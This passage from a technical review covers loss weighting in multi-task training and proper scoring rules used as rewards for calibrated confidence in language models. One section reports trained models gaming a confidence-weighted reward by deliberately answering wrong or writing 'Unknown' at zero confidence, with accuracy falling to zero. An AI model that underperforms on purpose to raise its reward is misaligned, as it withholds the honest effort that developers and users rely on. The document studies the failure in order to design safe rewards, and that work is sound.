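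The equal-return condition from the second section can explain both results. If all components have the same exponent α, the best shares are the same at every model size. If the exponents differ, the component with the smaller exponent should get a larger share as the model grows, because its returns diminish more slowly. Two translation tasks are more likely to have similar exponents than mathematics and general knowledge are.

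### Counting neurons

The effective number of parameters is only an equivalence between losses and doesn't show which parameters serve which task. Song and colleagues could directly count the neurons serving each task. They trained a network with 1,000 neurons to take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and output their squares. The loss was the weighted sum of the two squared errors, plus a penalty on parameter size, which left unneeded neurons unused. Every neuron in use served just one of the two squares.

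With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the first square got about 2.35 times as many neurons as the second. This ratio changed with the ratio of the weights but, as the second section noted, hardly changed when both weights were multiplied by the same number. Since the loss on each square was roughly proportional to 1/N, the power-law rule predicts a ratio of √3, or about 1.73, while dividing the neurons in proportion to the weights would give 3. The measured ratio is between the two. One possible reason is that the penalty applied to the size of the parameters, not the number of neurons, so some neurons may have been penalized more than others.

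The table compares the measured shares with those from the power-law rule for equally difficult components, with α = 1 for the two squares and α = 1/3 for the language tasks.

| Experiment | Component weight | Measured share | Share under the power-law rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares, Song and colleagues | 75% | 70% of neurons | 63% |
| Translation out of English, Fernandes and colleagues | 5% | More than 15% (effective) | 10% |
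| Translation into English, Fernandes and colleagues | 5% | More than 30% (effective) | 10% |
| One of four languages, Longpre and colleagues | 25% | About 71% (effective) | 25% |

The rule is most accurate when tasks have little in common. For translation out of English at higher weights, the measured share is close to p, and the rule with α = 1/3 never differs from p by more than about 6 percentage points, so these experiments can't easily distinguish the rule from simple proportionality. The rule also correctly predicts that the weights change the multiplier but not the exponent, at least when the tasks have equal exponents. It fails when training on one task improves another, because it assumes that the shares add up to 100%, while four languages at 71% each add up to 284%.

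In *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization*, Suteu and Serban (2025) looked for such sharing inside image-processing networks. For each task and filter (a unit that detects a local pattern), the networks learned a number between 0 and 1 that set how strongly the task used the filter. By their measure, most capacity was shared and no task dominated. But the measure makes sharing look common, because it would describe 75% of each task's capacity as shared even if two tasks had unrelated numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.

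### Features that get no capacity

The shares in these experiments change gradually with the weights. In the toy network of Scherlis and colleagues from the second section, the most important features can each get a full dimension and the least important can get none, while those in between share dimensions.

Scherlis and colleagues tested this on networks with six features and only three neurons, changing the importance of one feature while the other five stayed at 1. A feature's importance is its coefficient in the quantity the network has to predict, and it affects the loss in much the same way as a weight. For inputs with a kurtosis of 5, the researchers' formula gives the varied feature half a dimension if its importance is also 1, a full dimension if its importance is at least 1.43, and none if its importance is 0.625 or less. Trained networks followed the predicted pattern, including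 some with activation functions (the formulas that determine a neuron's output) that the theory doesn't cover.

A language or school subject contains many features, which may be why its share changes gradually. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) treat each subject as a long list of skills, from very common to very rare. A network with limited capacity learns only the skills in each subject that are more common than some cutoff. Lowering a subject's weight raises its cutoff a little, so the network drops only the rarest skills it would otherwise have learned. If the frequency of the skills follows a power law, the loss does too, and dividing capacity becomes the same problem as in the second section.

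A dataset whose facts all appear about equally often could behave differently, because the facts would all cross the cutoff together. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports this kind of jump. Models learned almost nothing from a small, knowledge-dense part of the training data until its proportion passed a threshold. The paper compares this to the knapsack problem from the previous section, since a model with limited capacity has to leave out whatever reduces the loss least. The threshold follows a power law in model size. A small positive weight can therefore have little or no benefit, especially in a small model.

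Indirect evidence suggests that large models also favour important features. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared separately trained language models with up to 30 billion parameters, looking for neurons in different models that respond to the same inputs. The number of matching neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so ten times as many neurons gave only three to five times as many matches. In larger models, the matching neurons also responded more selectively, often to a single concept.

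Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model in which the most important features have neurons mostly dedicated to them, while less important ones share neurons in ways that vary from network to network. The toy networks show a similar pattern. But the experiments didn't vary the importance of any feature, so they support the explanation without testing it directly.

### Whether the best weights depend on model size

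If the training data were unlimited and training found the lowest possible loss, a developer who wants a low weighted loss at the end of training would do best to train with those same weights, whatever the model size. For example, if the final score weights two tasks 3:1, a model that has reached the lowest possible 3:1 loss can't do worse on that score than a model of the same size trained with other weights.

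Training data is limited, which can shift the best weights. In Dai and Zheng's model, more examples of a skill reduce the noise in what the network learns about it. Harder skills need more examples, so the best training mixture gives them a larger share than their weight in the final score. The final score may also measure something that no mixture of the available data matches exactly.

*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) finds that the best mixture changes with the scale of training. Its researchers fitted a formula to small runs and used it to choose mixtures for 7-billion-parameter models. The mixture chosen to lower the loss on the OpenHermes dataset did better across their evaluations than equal proportions or the original ones. Li, Gu and Zhang extrapolated further, to a model with 55 billion parameters that uses 1.2 billion of them for each word. Their formula, which lets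 the effects of mixture and size interact, improved benchmark results by up to 3% over earlier methods and halved the computation needed to find a mixture. A survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), also concludes that how mixtures compare depends on scale.

*Domain2Vec* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its researchers mixed web text with knowledge-rich text in six proportions, from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points, and tested the models on 20 sets of text. The ranking of the mixtures was almost identical for models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Royer and colleagues likewise found that the ranking of weights changed little between smaller and larger versions of the same image network.

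These results are compatible if the best weights change only a little. If the best proportion rose from 55% to 65%, an experiment with steps of 20 points could still rank 60% first both times. A small model may therefore be good enough to rule out poor mixtures, but not to find the exact optimum for a much larger model. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) also cautions that small trials may repeat a limited high-quality dataset a different number of times than the full run does.

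Royer and colleagues trained networks to recognise objects in six styles of image, including photographs, paintings and sketches, and searched for weights that worked better than equal ones. Equal weights were rarely best, even when the goal was the plain average across tasks. The weights they found raised average accuracy from 46.8% to 48.0% in a narrow network, and from 48.8% to 49.3% in a version four times as wide. The second gain may be smaller because styles compete less in a bigger network, but two networks are too few to establish a trend.

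### Networks large enough to fit everything

With enough capacity, the competition can disappear, as in the example where each task had its own parameter. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that for k tasks with n training examples, a simple network with nk neurons in its hidden layer can reach zero training loss on every task at once. That solution minimises the weighted loss for every choice of weights. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it, and it doesn't cover performance on new examples.

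Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs in 10,000 photographs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. These weights applied to groups of examples for a single estimate, not to separate estimates. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the photographs there was no clear relation. For a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label.

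The log score helps explain why the effect fades. Let z be the margin, which is the logarithm of the odds that the network gives to the correct label. When z is large, the loss on an example is about e^(−z). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w·e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w)),

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. Once a network labels every training example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by making all its margins larger. A fixed difference of 5.5 matters when the margins are around 10, but hardly at all when they are around 1,000.

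For simple linear classifiers, theorists have proved that the boundary between the classes approaches the one with the largest possible minimum margin, which doesn't depend on the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally explained the effect for neural networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting lasted better if training stopped early or penalised large parameters, which probably keeps the margins from growing so much. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, did not help. Removing some of the photographs of one class had a clear effect on the final network, even when the researchers weighted the loss to compensate. Removing photographs changes which examples the network has to fit, whereas showing the same photographs more often would be equivalent to weighting them.

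Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the shape of the loss is to blame, not the size of the network. They replace the exponential tail with one that falls as 1/z^α, where α is now a number the designer chooses. Since

w/z^α = 1/(z/w^(1/α))^α,

a weight now divides the margin by a constant factor instead of subtracting a constant amount. If α = 1, a weight of 9 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 9, and this remains true however large the margins become. In experiments on images, the new loss gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than a weighted log score. The researchers judged it by how often it chose the right label, so the results don't show whether its outputs would be good probabilities.

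These findings are consistent with the translation experiments, where the models were too small for the amount of data and the weights still mattered at the end of training. Many practical training runs also stop long before the effect of the weights disappears. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the more extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to reach their final effect, while developers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four passes.

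## Training experiments that score an answer and its confidence together

The tasks in the previous section had separate outcomes. For example, improving a German translation does not change what counts as a good Chinese one. But when a language model answers a question and then states how sure it is, its confidence is about the answer it chose, so it can't maximise each part of a summed score separately, as the first section noted.

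The simplest score of this kind gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts k times the Brier score of the stated confidence q. A right answer therefore scores 1 − k(1 − q)², and a wrong one scores −kq².

### What being right is worth

If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is still q = p, for any positive k. The expected reward is then

p − kp(1 − p),

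and its slope is

1 − k(1 − 2p).

The slope is the value of a small improvement in accuracy. The table gives it for four values of k.

| Chance of being right | k = 0 | k = ½ | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

For any k, the expected reward runs from 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong to 1 for one that is certain to be right, so its average slope is always 1. Raising k shifts the reward for accuracy from questions the model usually gets wrong to those it usually gets right. At k = 1, the expected reward is p², where p is the chance of success. Raising p from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected reward, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925.

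At k = 2, a model can sometimes score higher by answering wrong on purpose. Suppose its probability p of answering correctly is 0.4. An honest attempt, with a stated confidence of 0.4, scores 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08 on average. An answer the model knows is wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, scores exactly 0. A deliberate error scores higher on average than an honest attempt whenever p is below 1 − 1/k.

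The expected Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), is as high at p = 0 as at p = 1, so an answer certain to be wrong scores as well as one certain to be right. This is harmless when a forecaster can't control the outcome, but here the model can guarantee failure by writing nonsense.

### Training with equal weights

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposed the reward with k = 1 and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so expressing doubt does not raise the score.

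The proof that RLCR rewards both honesty and accuracy has two steps. The bonus for a right answer doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so honesty remains optimal. Given honesty, the expected reward rises with p. The same argument works for any proper score if the bonus is large enough. With a bonus of λ, the slope of the expected reward is λ + G′(p), so λ must be at least as large as the steepest fall in G. For the Brier score, λ must be at least 1. For the log score, no bonus is large enough, because G falls infinitely steeply at p = 0.

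Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the log score on a toy task. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give up by submitting an invalid answer with zero confidence. Under the log score, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, giving up has a higher expected score than guessing whenever the chance of success is below about 65%, which covers most cases in this task. The model trained this way gave up almost every time and got nothing right. The model trained with the Brier score kept guessing and was right 34% of the time.

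The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. One set of runs trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. The researchers deleted one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that low confidence would often be justified. Another set of runs used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The researchers repeated the HotpotQA runs with two other models.

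The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping answers by stated confidence.

| Model and training data | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
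| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Correctness-only training is slightly ahead on accuracy in every row, but the HotpotQA test has only 1,000 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The improvement in calibration is far too large to be chance, though it is smaller for Qwen3-8B than for the other two models. On six datasets unlike HotpotQA, the Qwen2.5 model trained with RLCR had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after correctness-only training and 0.40 before any training.

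On HotpotQA, RLCR improved the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, mostly by avoiding constant claims of near-certainty. The correctness-only model almost always claimed to be 90% to 100% sure. A model with RLCR's accuracy that stated 62% every time would be calibrated overall and score about 0.24, without distinguishing between individual questions. Only about 0.03 of the improvement therefore comes from telling likely successes from likely failures.

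Estimating confidence also takes up much of the computation. The RLCR model's responses averaged 249 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 92 for the correctness-only model, because RLCR responses include a written analysis of what might be wrong. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip this analysis, the average fell by more than half, to 113 tokens. Accuracy hardly changed, but the confidence estimates got modestly worse, with calibration error rising from 0.03 to 0.09 and the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23.

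They also removed the reward for correct answers, starting from a model already trained for correctness. Accuracy fell to zero, and the model wrote empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. This is what the formula predicts, since an honest attempt with a 63% chance of success has an expected score of −0.23, while a certain failure with zero confidence scores 0. In another run, the researchers let the Brier reward change only the analysis and the stated confidence, not the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62%, with a calibration error of 0.08. This separates the two components again, because the model can no longer improve its confidence score by choosing a different answer.

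### When deliberate error pays

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test for whether a reward can encourage deliberate error. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Under a proper rule, a model with probability p of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, and the slope of that maximum with respect to p is f(p) − g(p). As confidence increases, f never falls and g never rises, so the slope is smallest at zero confidence. The reward therefore doesn't encourage deliberate error if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is zero.

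With a Brier penalty of weight k, a right answer at zero confidence scores 1 − k and a wrong one scores 0. At the same stated confidence, a right answer is therefore guaranteed to score at least as high as a wrong one only if k is at most 1. At k = 2 and a stated confidence of 10%, a right answer scores −0.62 and a wrong one −0.02, so the model gets a higher reward for the wrong answer.

Tan and colleagues also show that every safe reward is a mixture of simple quizzes, plus at most a fixed bonus for right answers. This resembles how Reid and Williamson describe proper scores as mixtures of simple decisions. In each quiz, a right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering has a positive expected score if the chance of being right is above t. The model's stated confidence determines which quizzes it answers. In every quiz, lowering its chance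 of being right never raises its expected score. The reward with k = 1 is the mixture that gives a quiz with threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t).

They then trained Qwen 2.5 (3B), a smaller model, with safe and unsafe rewards. The table shows its accuracy on test questions from each dataset.

| Dataset | Correctness only | k = 1 | k = 2 | Log score with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
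| BigMath | 67.4% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 63.4% |
| HotpotQA with some sources removed | 42.0% | 41.7% | 28.6% | 9.5% |
| DeepMath | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At k = 2, the model stopped answering any DeepMath questions correctly. On HotpotQA with sources removed, accuracy fell proportionally more when relevant sources were missing. It fell from 63% to 53% when both relevant sources were present, from 42% to 23% when one was missing, and from 21% to 10% when both were missing. Towards the end of training, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

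The formula explains why this can happen but doesn't predict on which datasets. According to the formula, a model trained with k = 2 should give up on every question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. Yet on the hardest third of BigMath, the model's accuracy was 32%, the same as with correctness-only training. A developer could therefore test a faulty reward on one dataset, see no problem, and then lose most of the model's accuracy on another.

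Tan and colleagues leave the exact conditions for future work. The outcome may depend on whether accuracy rises before confidence falls. During training, the extra reward for being right depends on the model's stated confidence q, not on its true chance of success. At k = 2 this reward is 4q − 1. On all four datasets the model began with an average stated confidence of at least 80%, so it had a strong incentive to improve its answers. If confidence falls below 1/4 before accuracy improves, the extra reward becomes negative and the model gains more by being wrong. If accuracy rises quickly, confidence never falls that far.

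The starting accuracies fit this explanation loosely. The model started at 16% on DeepMath, where it collapsed, and at 44% on ordinary HotpotQA, where it didn't. It started at only 25% on BigMath, but its accuracy there could rise to 67%. On HotpotQA with sources removed, it started at 28%, and many questions remained hard because the text needed to answer them was gone.

The researchers repeated two of the experiments with Qwen 3 (4B). On HotpotQA with sources removed, k = 2 lowered accuracy from 44% to 37%, a smaller drop than the other model's. On DeepMath the model didn't collapse, but badly formatted responses make those accuracies hard to compare.

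### Safe rewards that still weaken the incentive

A reward can pass the test and still give very little incentive for accuracy on hard questions. Tan and colleagues arranged eight safe rewards along a spectrum, all scaled so that a fully confident right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Correctness alone is at one end, followed by three "overconfidence" rewards, which penalise excess confidence less than an equal shortfall. The Brier reward with k = 1 comes next and penalises both errors equally. The last three, two "underconfidence" rewards and a Brier–log hybrid, penalise excess confidence more than an equal shortfall.

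Since each expected-reward curve runs from 0 to 1, these rewards differ only in how the slope varies with p. The overconfidence rewards have most of their curvature near p = 0, so the slope rises early and hard questions are worth some effort, while the rewards at the other end have most of theirs near p = 1. The table's second column shows how much more a right answer earns than a wrong one at a stated confidence of 20%.

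| Reward | Extra for being right at 20% confidence | Qwen 3, HotpotQA with sources removed: accuracy | Same: calibration error | Qwen 2.5, DeepMath: accuracy | Same: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 43.7% | 0.38 | 42.4% | 0.57 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.90 | 43.3% | 0.33 | 42.0% | 0.08 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.58 | 43.2% | 0.21 | 42.9% | 0.02 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.47 | 42.0% | 0.14 | 41.4% | 0.03 |
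| Brier, k = 1 | 0.40 | 41.7% | 0.15 | 40.6% | 0.05 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.34 | 41.9% | 0.14 | 41.6% | 0.03 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.29 | 41.7% | 0.16 | 39.2% | 0.04 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.22 | 41.0% | 0.18 | 26.4% | 0.03 |

Qwen 3's accuracy falls almost in step with the second column, though by less than 3 points in all. Qwen 2.5's accuracy on DeepMath changes little until the hybrid, where it drops by 16 points. Under the hybrid, a model never gains by answering wrongly on purpose, but it gains very little by honestly attempting a hard question. Tan and colleagues describe the accuracies under the safe rewards as largely similar to those from correctness-only training, which is fair for most of their runs but not for Qwen 2.5's hybrid run on DeepMath. Qwen 2.5 shows no clear trend on BigMath or on ordinary HotpotQA, where it answers about two thirds of the questions correctly.

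In these two experiments, accuracy and calibration trade off over only part of the reward spectrum. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the milder overconfidence rewards greatly reduce calibration error and lower accuracy by at most about 2 points. Moving beyond the Brier reward does not clearly improve calibration further. As intended, models are generally less overconfident on average towards the underconfidence end.

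### Forecasting questions that are mostly too hard

News events are a hard test of the reward with k = 1, because even a good forecaster is usually wrong about them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer with one name or short phrase and the probability that it is right. They compared three rewards, which they call accuracy, Brier score, and accuracy plus Brier score.

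These names are misleading in the terms used here. Chandak and colleagues use "Brier score" to mean a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. They derive it from a multi-outcome version of the Brier score and point out that it equals the whole RLCR reward. Adding accuracy to it gives 2 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, which is twice the reward with k = ½. The experiment therefore compares k = 0, k = 1 and k = ½. It doesn't test training on a confidence score alone, which reduced accuracy to almost nothing in the other studies.

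The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of responses when k = 1, and in about 4% when k = ½. The lower weight also gave better accuracy and an equally good score on the researchers' Brier measure. Training for accuracy alone produced confidences so poor that the model would have scored higher by always stating zero.

The slope formula accounts for the direction of this result. For a guess with a 5% chance of being right, the slope is 0.1 at k = 1 and 0.55 at k = ½. Because the researchers' sum is twice the k = ½ reward, the slope the model faced was actually 1.1, eleven times as large. (Doubling a reward doesn't change which response is best, but it can change how quickly a model learns.)

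The formula alone does not explain so many "Unknown" answers, since a guess stated with its true probability p still has an expected score of p², which is more than zero. But this advantage is so small that slight overconfidence removes it. At k = 1, a guess with probability p and stated confidence q has an expected score of 2pq − q², which is negative whenever q is more than twice p. If a model states 15% confidence in a guess that has a 5% chance of being right, its expected score is −0.0075, so "Unknown" is the better response. At k = ½, the same guess has an expected score of 0.021, and guessing is worthwhile up to a stated confidence of about 28%.

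Learning from samples makes the problem worse. In training, the model gave eight responses to each question. If each has a 5% chance of being correct, all eight are wrong about two thirds of the time, and when they are, the least confident one scores highest. A correct guess stated at 5% confidence scores only 0.0975 at k = 1, compared with 1.0975 under the sum. Chandak and colleagues likewise attribute the "Unknown" answers to the low reward for correct low-confidence guesses, which discourages the model from exploring possible answers.

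This comparison used one model and 207 validation questions from a single newspaper. The difference between 40% and 4% is too large to be sampling error, but the smaller differences in accuracy are less certain. The researchers used the summed reward to train their final model, OpenForecaster-8B. On 302 separate questions, it had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

### How much weight the confidence term needs

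In theory, any positive weight on the confidence score makes honest confidence optimal, so a low weight should hurt calibration only because it pushes the model less during a limited training run. The experiments by Tan and colleagues on ordinary HotpotQA show how strong that push needs to be. Every reward in the table includes 1 point for a right answer, and none led the model to give up on this dataset.

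| Confidence term | Weight | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65.7% | 0.33 |
| Brier | 1 | 65.0% | 0.12 |
| Brier | 2 | 65.1% | 0.11 |
| Log | 0.19 | 65.4% | 0.15 |
| Log | 1 | 64.7% | 0.08 |

Doubling the weight on the Brier score made almost no difference. Cutting the weight on the log score by four fifths, to 0.19, preserved more than two thirds of its benefit. It also removed the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because at that weight the incentive exists only for confidences below 1/203, and the lowest confidence the model could state was 1/202. On DeepMath, the lower weight gave 43.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.06, whereas a weight of 1 reduced accuracy to zero.

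Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, compared the results of training on mathematics with several rewards. One of them modifies the Brier reward so that right answers score higher than wrong ones by a guaranteed gap, even at zero confidence. This has much the same effect as lowering k below 1. Accuracy was 72.0% with the gap and 73.1% with plain RLCR, and the confidences ranked answers about equally well. So the extra reward for correctness, which helped on news forecasts, did not help here. That fits the slope formula, because the model gets most of these problems right.

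In the same comparison, correctness-only training reached 70.3%, nearly 3 points below RLCR. Damani and colleagues had trained on the same kind of problems, tested on the same three benchmarks, and found the two methods almost equal. Differences of 2 or 3 points between such runs may therefore reflect the details of training more than the reward.

Whether dropping the Brier term matters also depends on how people will use the confidences. Suppose a user accepts a model's most confident answers and passes the rest to an expert. One measure is the average error rate among the accepted answers as the user accepts more and more of them. Dropping the Brier term raised it from 19.3% with RLCR to 31.0% with correctness-only training. But dropping the term barely changed the share of answers the user can accept while keeping the error rate at or below 5%, which was 0.8% with the term and 0.0% without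 it.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach blame confidences that cluster near 0 and 1. If a model gives its highest confidence to a large group of answers and more than 5% of them are wrong, the user can't accept any answer in the group. The curvature formula may explain why the Brier score does little to break up such a group. Splitting a group of answers at 95% into equal halves at 94% and 96% improves the expected score by only 0.0001.

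Their own method, CARE, compares the model's confidence in each answer with its confidence on other questions. It finds the threshold above which the error rate stays within a chosen limit, then rewards right answers above that threshold and wrong answers below it. It also rewards the model for varying its confidence. The share of mathematics answers a user could accept at a 5% error rate rose from 0.8% to 42.4%, with the same 73.1% accuracy as RLCR. On other subjects the share rose from 4.9% to 15.9%, but accuracy fell from 56.6% to 53.6%.

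## Training experiments that change only the shape of the score

In the previous section, the model could change its chance of being right. A forecaster who gives the probability of a flood or an election result usually can't change the outcome, so the shape of the score affects only how accurate the probability is. Several researchers have measured this effect by training models on the same data with different proper scores.

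### A score as a mixture of decisions

Reid and Williamson describe every proper score for a yes/no event as a weighted mixture of simple decisions. Suppose many households read the same flood forecast, and each moves its furniture upstairs if the forecast probability is above its own threshold c. A household loses c if it moves the furniture and there is no flood, and 1 − c if it leaves the furniture and there is a flood. Given these losses, a household does best to move its furniture exactly when the true probability is above c.

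Let w(c) be the density of households with thresholds near c. If the forecast is q, the total cost of their mistakes is

The penalty for a forecast of q is ∫ (1 − c)w(c) dc from q to 1 if there is a flood, and ∫ c·w(c) dc from 0 to q if there isn't.

Suppose the forecast is 0.3 and the flood comes. The households with thresholds above 0.3 have left their furniture downstairs. If w(c) = 2 everywhere, their total cost is 0.7² = 0.49, which is the Brier penalty. If w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), their total cost is −ln 0.3 = 1.20, which is the log penalty.

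The weight function w is the curvature G″ from the second section. If the true probability is p, only households with thresholds c between p and q make the wrong decision, and each loses |c − p| on average. When q is close to p, these losses add up to about ½w(p)(q − p)².

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace this representation to work from 1966 onwards. They also introduce a family of scores with weights proportional to c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1), the formula for the beta distribution. By choosing α and β, a designer can put the weight almost anywhere.

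| α and β | Name of the score | Where the weight lies |
|---|---|---|
| −½ and −½ | Boosting loss | 127 times as much at 1% as at 50% |
| 0 and 0 | Log | 25 times as much at 1% as at 50% |
| 1 and 1 | Brier | The same everywhere |
| 2 and 8 | Beta(2,8) | 98% of it below 50% |
| 8 and 8 | Beta(8,8) | 90% of it between 30% and 70% |
| Equal and growing without limit | Misclassification | All of it at 50% |

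Boosting combines many simple classifiers. The last row is the V-shaped rule from an earlier section, with its tip at 50%.

### Which errors a limited model keeps

As noted in the first section, with enough data the choice of proper score matters only for a model that can't give the true probability in every case. Such a model has to trade accuracy for some households against accuracy for others.

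Suppose a model with only one adjustable number forecasts floods in two valleys, always giving the second valley twice the probability of the first. If the true probabilities are 5% and 10%, every strictly proper score leads to exactly those forecasts. If they are 5% and 30%, the best compromise depends on the score.

| Score | Forecast where the truth is 5% | Forecast where the truth is 30% |
|---|---|---|
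| Log | 12.0% | 24.0% |
| Brier | 13.0% | 26.0% |
| Beta(8,8) | 14.9% | 29.9% |

At the best setting, the two errors balance:

w(q₁)(q₁ − p₁) + 2w(q₂)(q₂ − p₂) = 0.

The 2 is there because the second forecast moves twice as fast as the first. At the log score's solution, w is 1.73 times as large for the first valley as for the second. A Brier score with a weight of 1.73 on the first valley and 1 on the second gives the same forecasts as the log score. In this example, changing the score's shape is equivalent to changing the weights on the two valleys.

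Buja and colleagues show the same effect on simulated data, using an example from David Hand and Veronica Vinciotti. The probability of an event rises like a spiral staircase around one corner of a square, so the line where it crosses 30% is straight but not parallel to the line where it crosses 50%. A standard linear model can only produce parallel lines. Training it with the log score gave a 30% line roughly parallel to the true 50% line, while training it with a beta score centred on 30% gave one close to the true 30% line.

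The effect was smaller on real medical records. Buja and colleagues trained linear models to predict diabetes in 724 people, using either the log score or a beta score centred on 90%. The beta score gave clearly better decisions at a threshold of 95%, borderline gains at 90% and slightly worse decisions at 50%. They expect less benefit for flexible models, which have fewer errors to redistribute.

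### Five scores for one language model

Large language models are flexible, but their training is short and their evidence is incomplete. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events with five proper scores as the reward. The model read summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, reasoned about them and gave one probability. One question was whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff in February 2026.

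The training set had 7,076 questions, and the model wrote eight responses to each. Turtel and colleagues did not divide the rewards by their spread, since that can distort a proper score, as the next section explains. The test set had 965 questions, 28.5% of which had the answer "yes", and each model answered every question five times.

| Training score | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking accuracy | Average tokens per response |
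|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 74.1% | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 75.1% | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 73.5% | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 73.7% | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 73.7% | 2,692 |
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 72.5% | 663 |

Ranking accuracy is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't. For comparison, always forecasting 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204.

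Training with any of the scores helped. The Brier-trained model improved on the untrained one by 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.012 to 0.031. The first four trained models are within about 0.003 of one another, which is small given that uncertainty. The Beta(8,8) model did worse than those four and is almost as badly calibrated as the untrained model. The Beta(8,8) score gives a model little incentive to be precise about unlikely events. If the true probability is 5%, it penalizes a forecast of 15% about a hundredth as much as a Brier score with the same total weight would.

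The five models differed much more in how much they reasoned than in how accurate they were. The Beta(8,8) model's responses were more than seven times as long as the spherical model's, yet it had the worst Brier score of the five. The log-trained model wrote less than half as much as the Brier-trained one and did about equally well. All five had the same number of training steps and responses, but not the same amount of computation, because longer responses use more.

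### Different routes to the same score

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how much of each model's improvement came from changes in bias, noise and information. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, and information is variation that is related to it. The table gives each contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score, with positive numbers for improvements.

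| Training score | From less bias | From less noise | From more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

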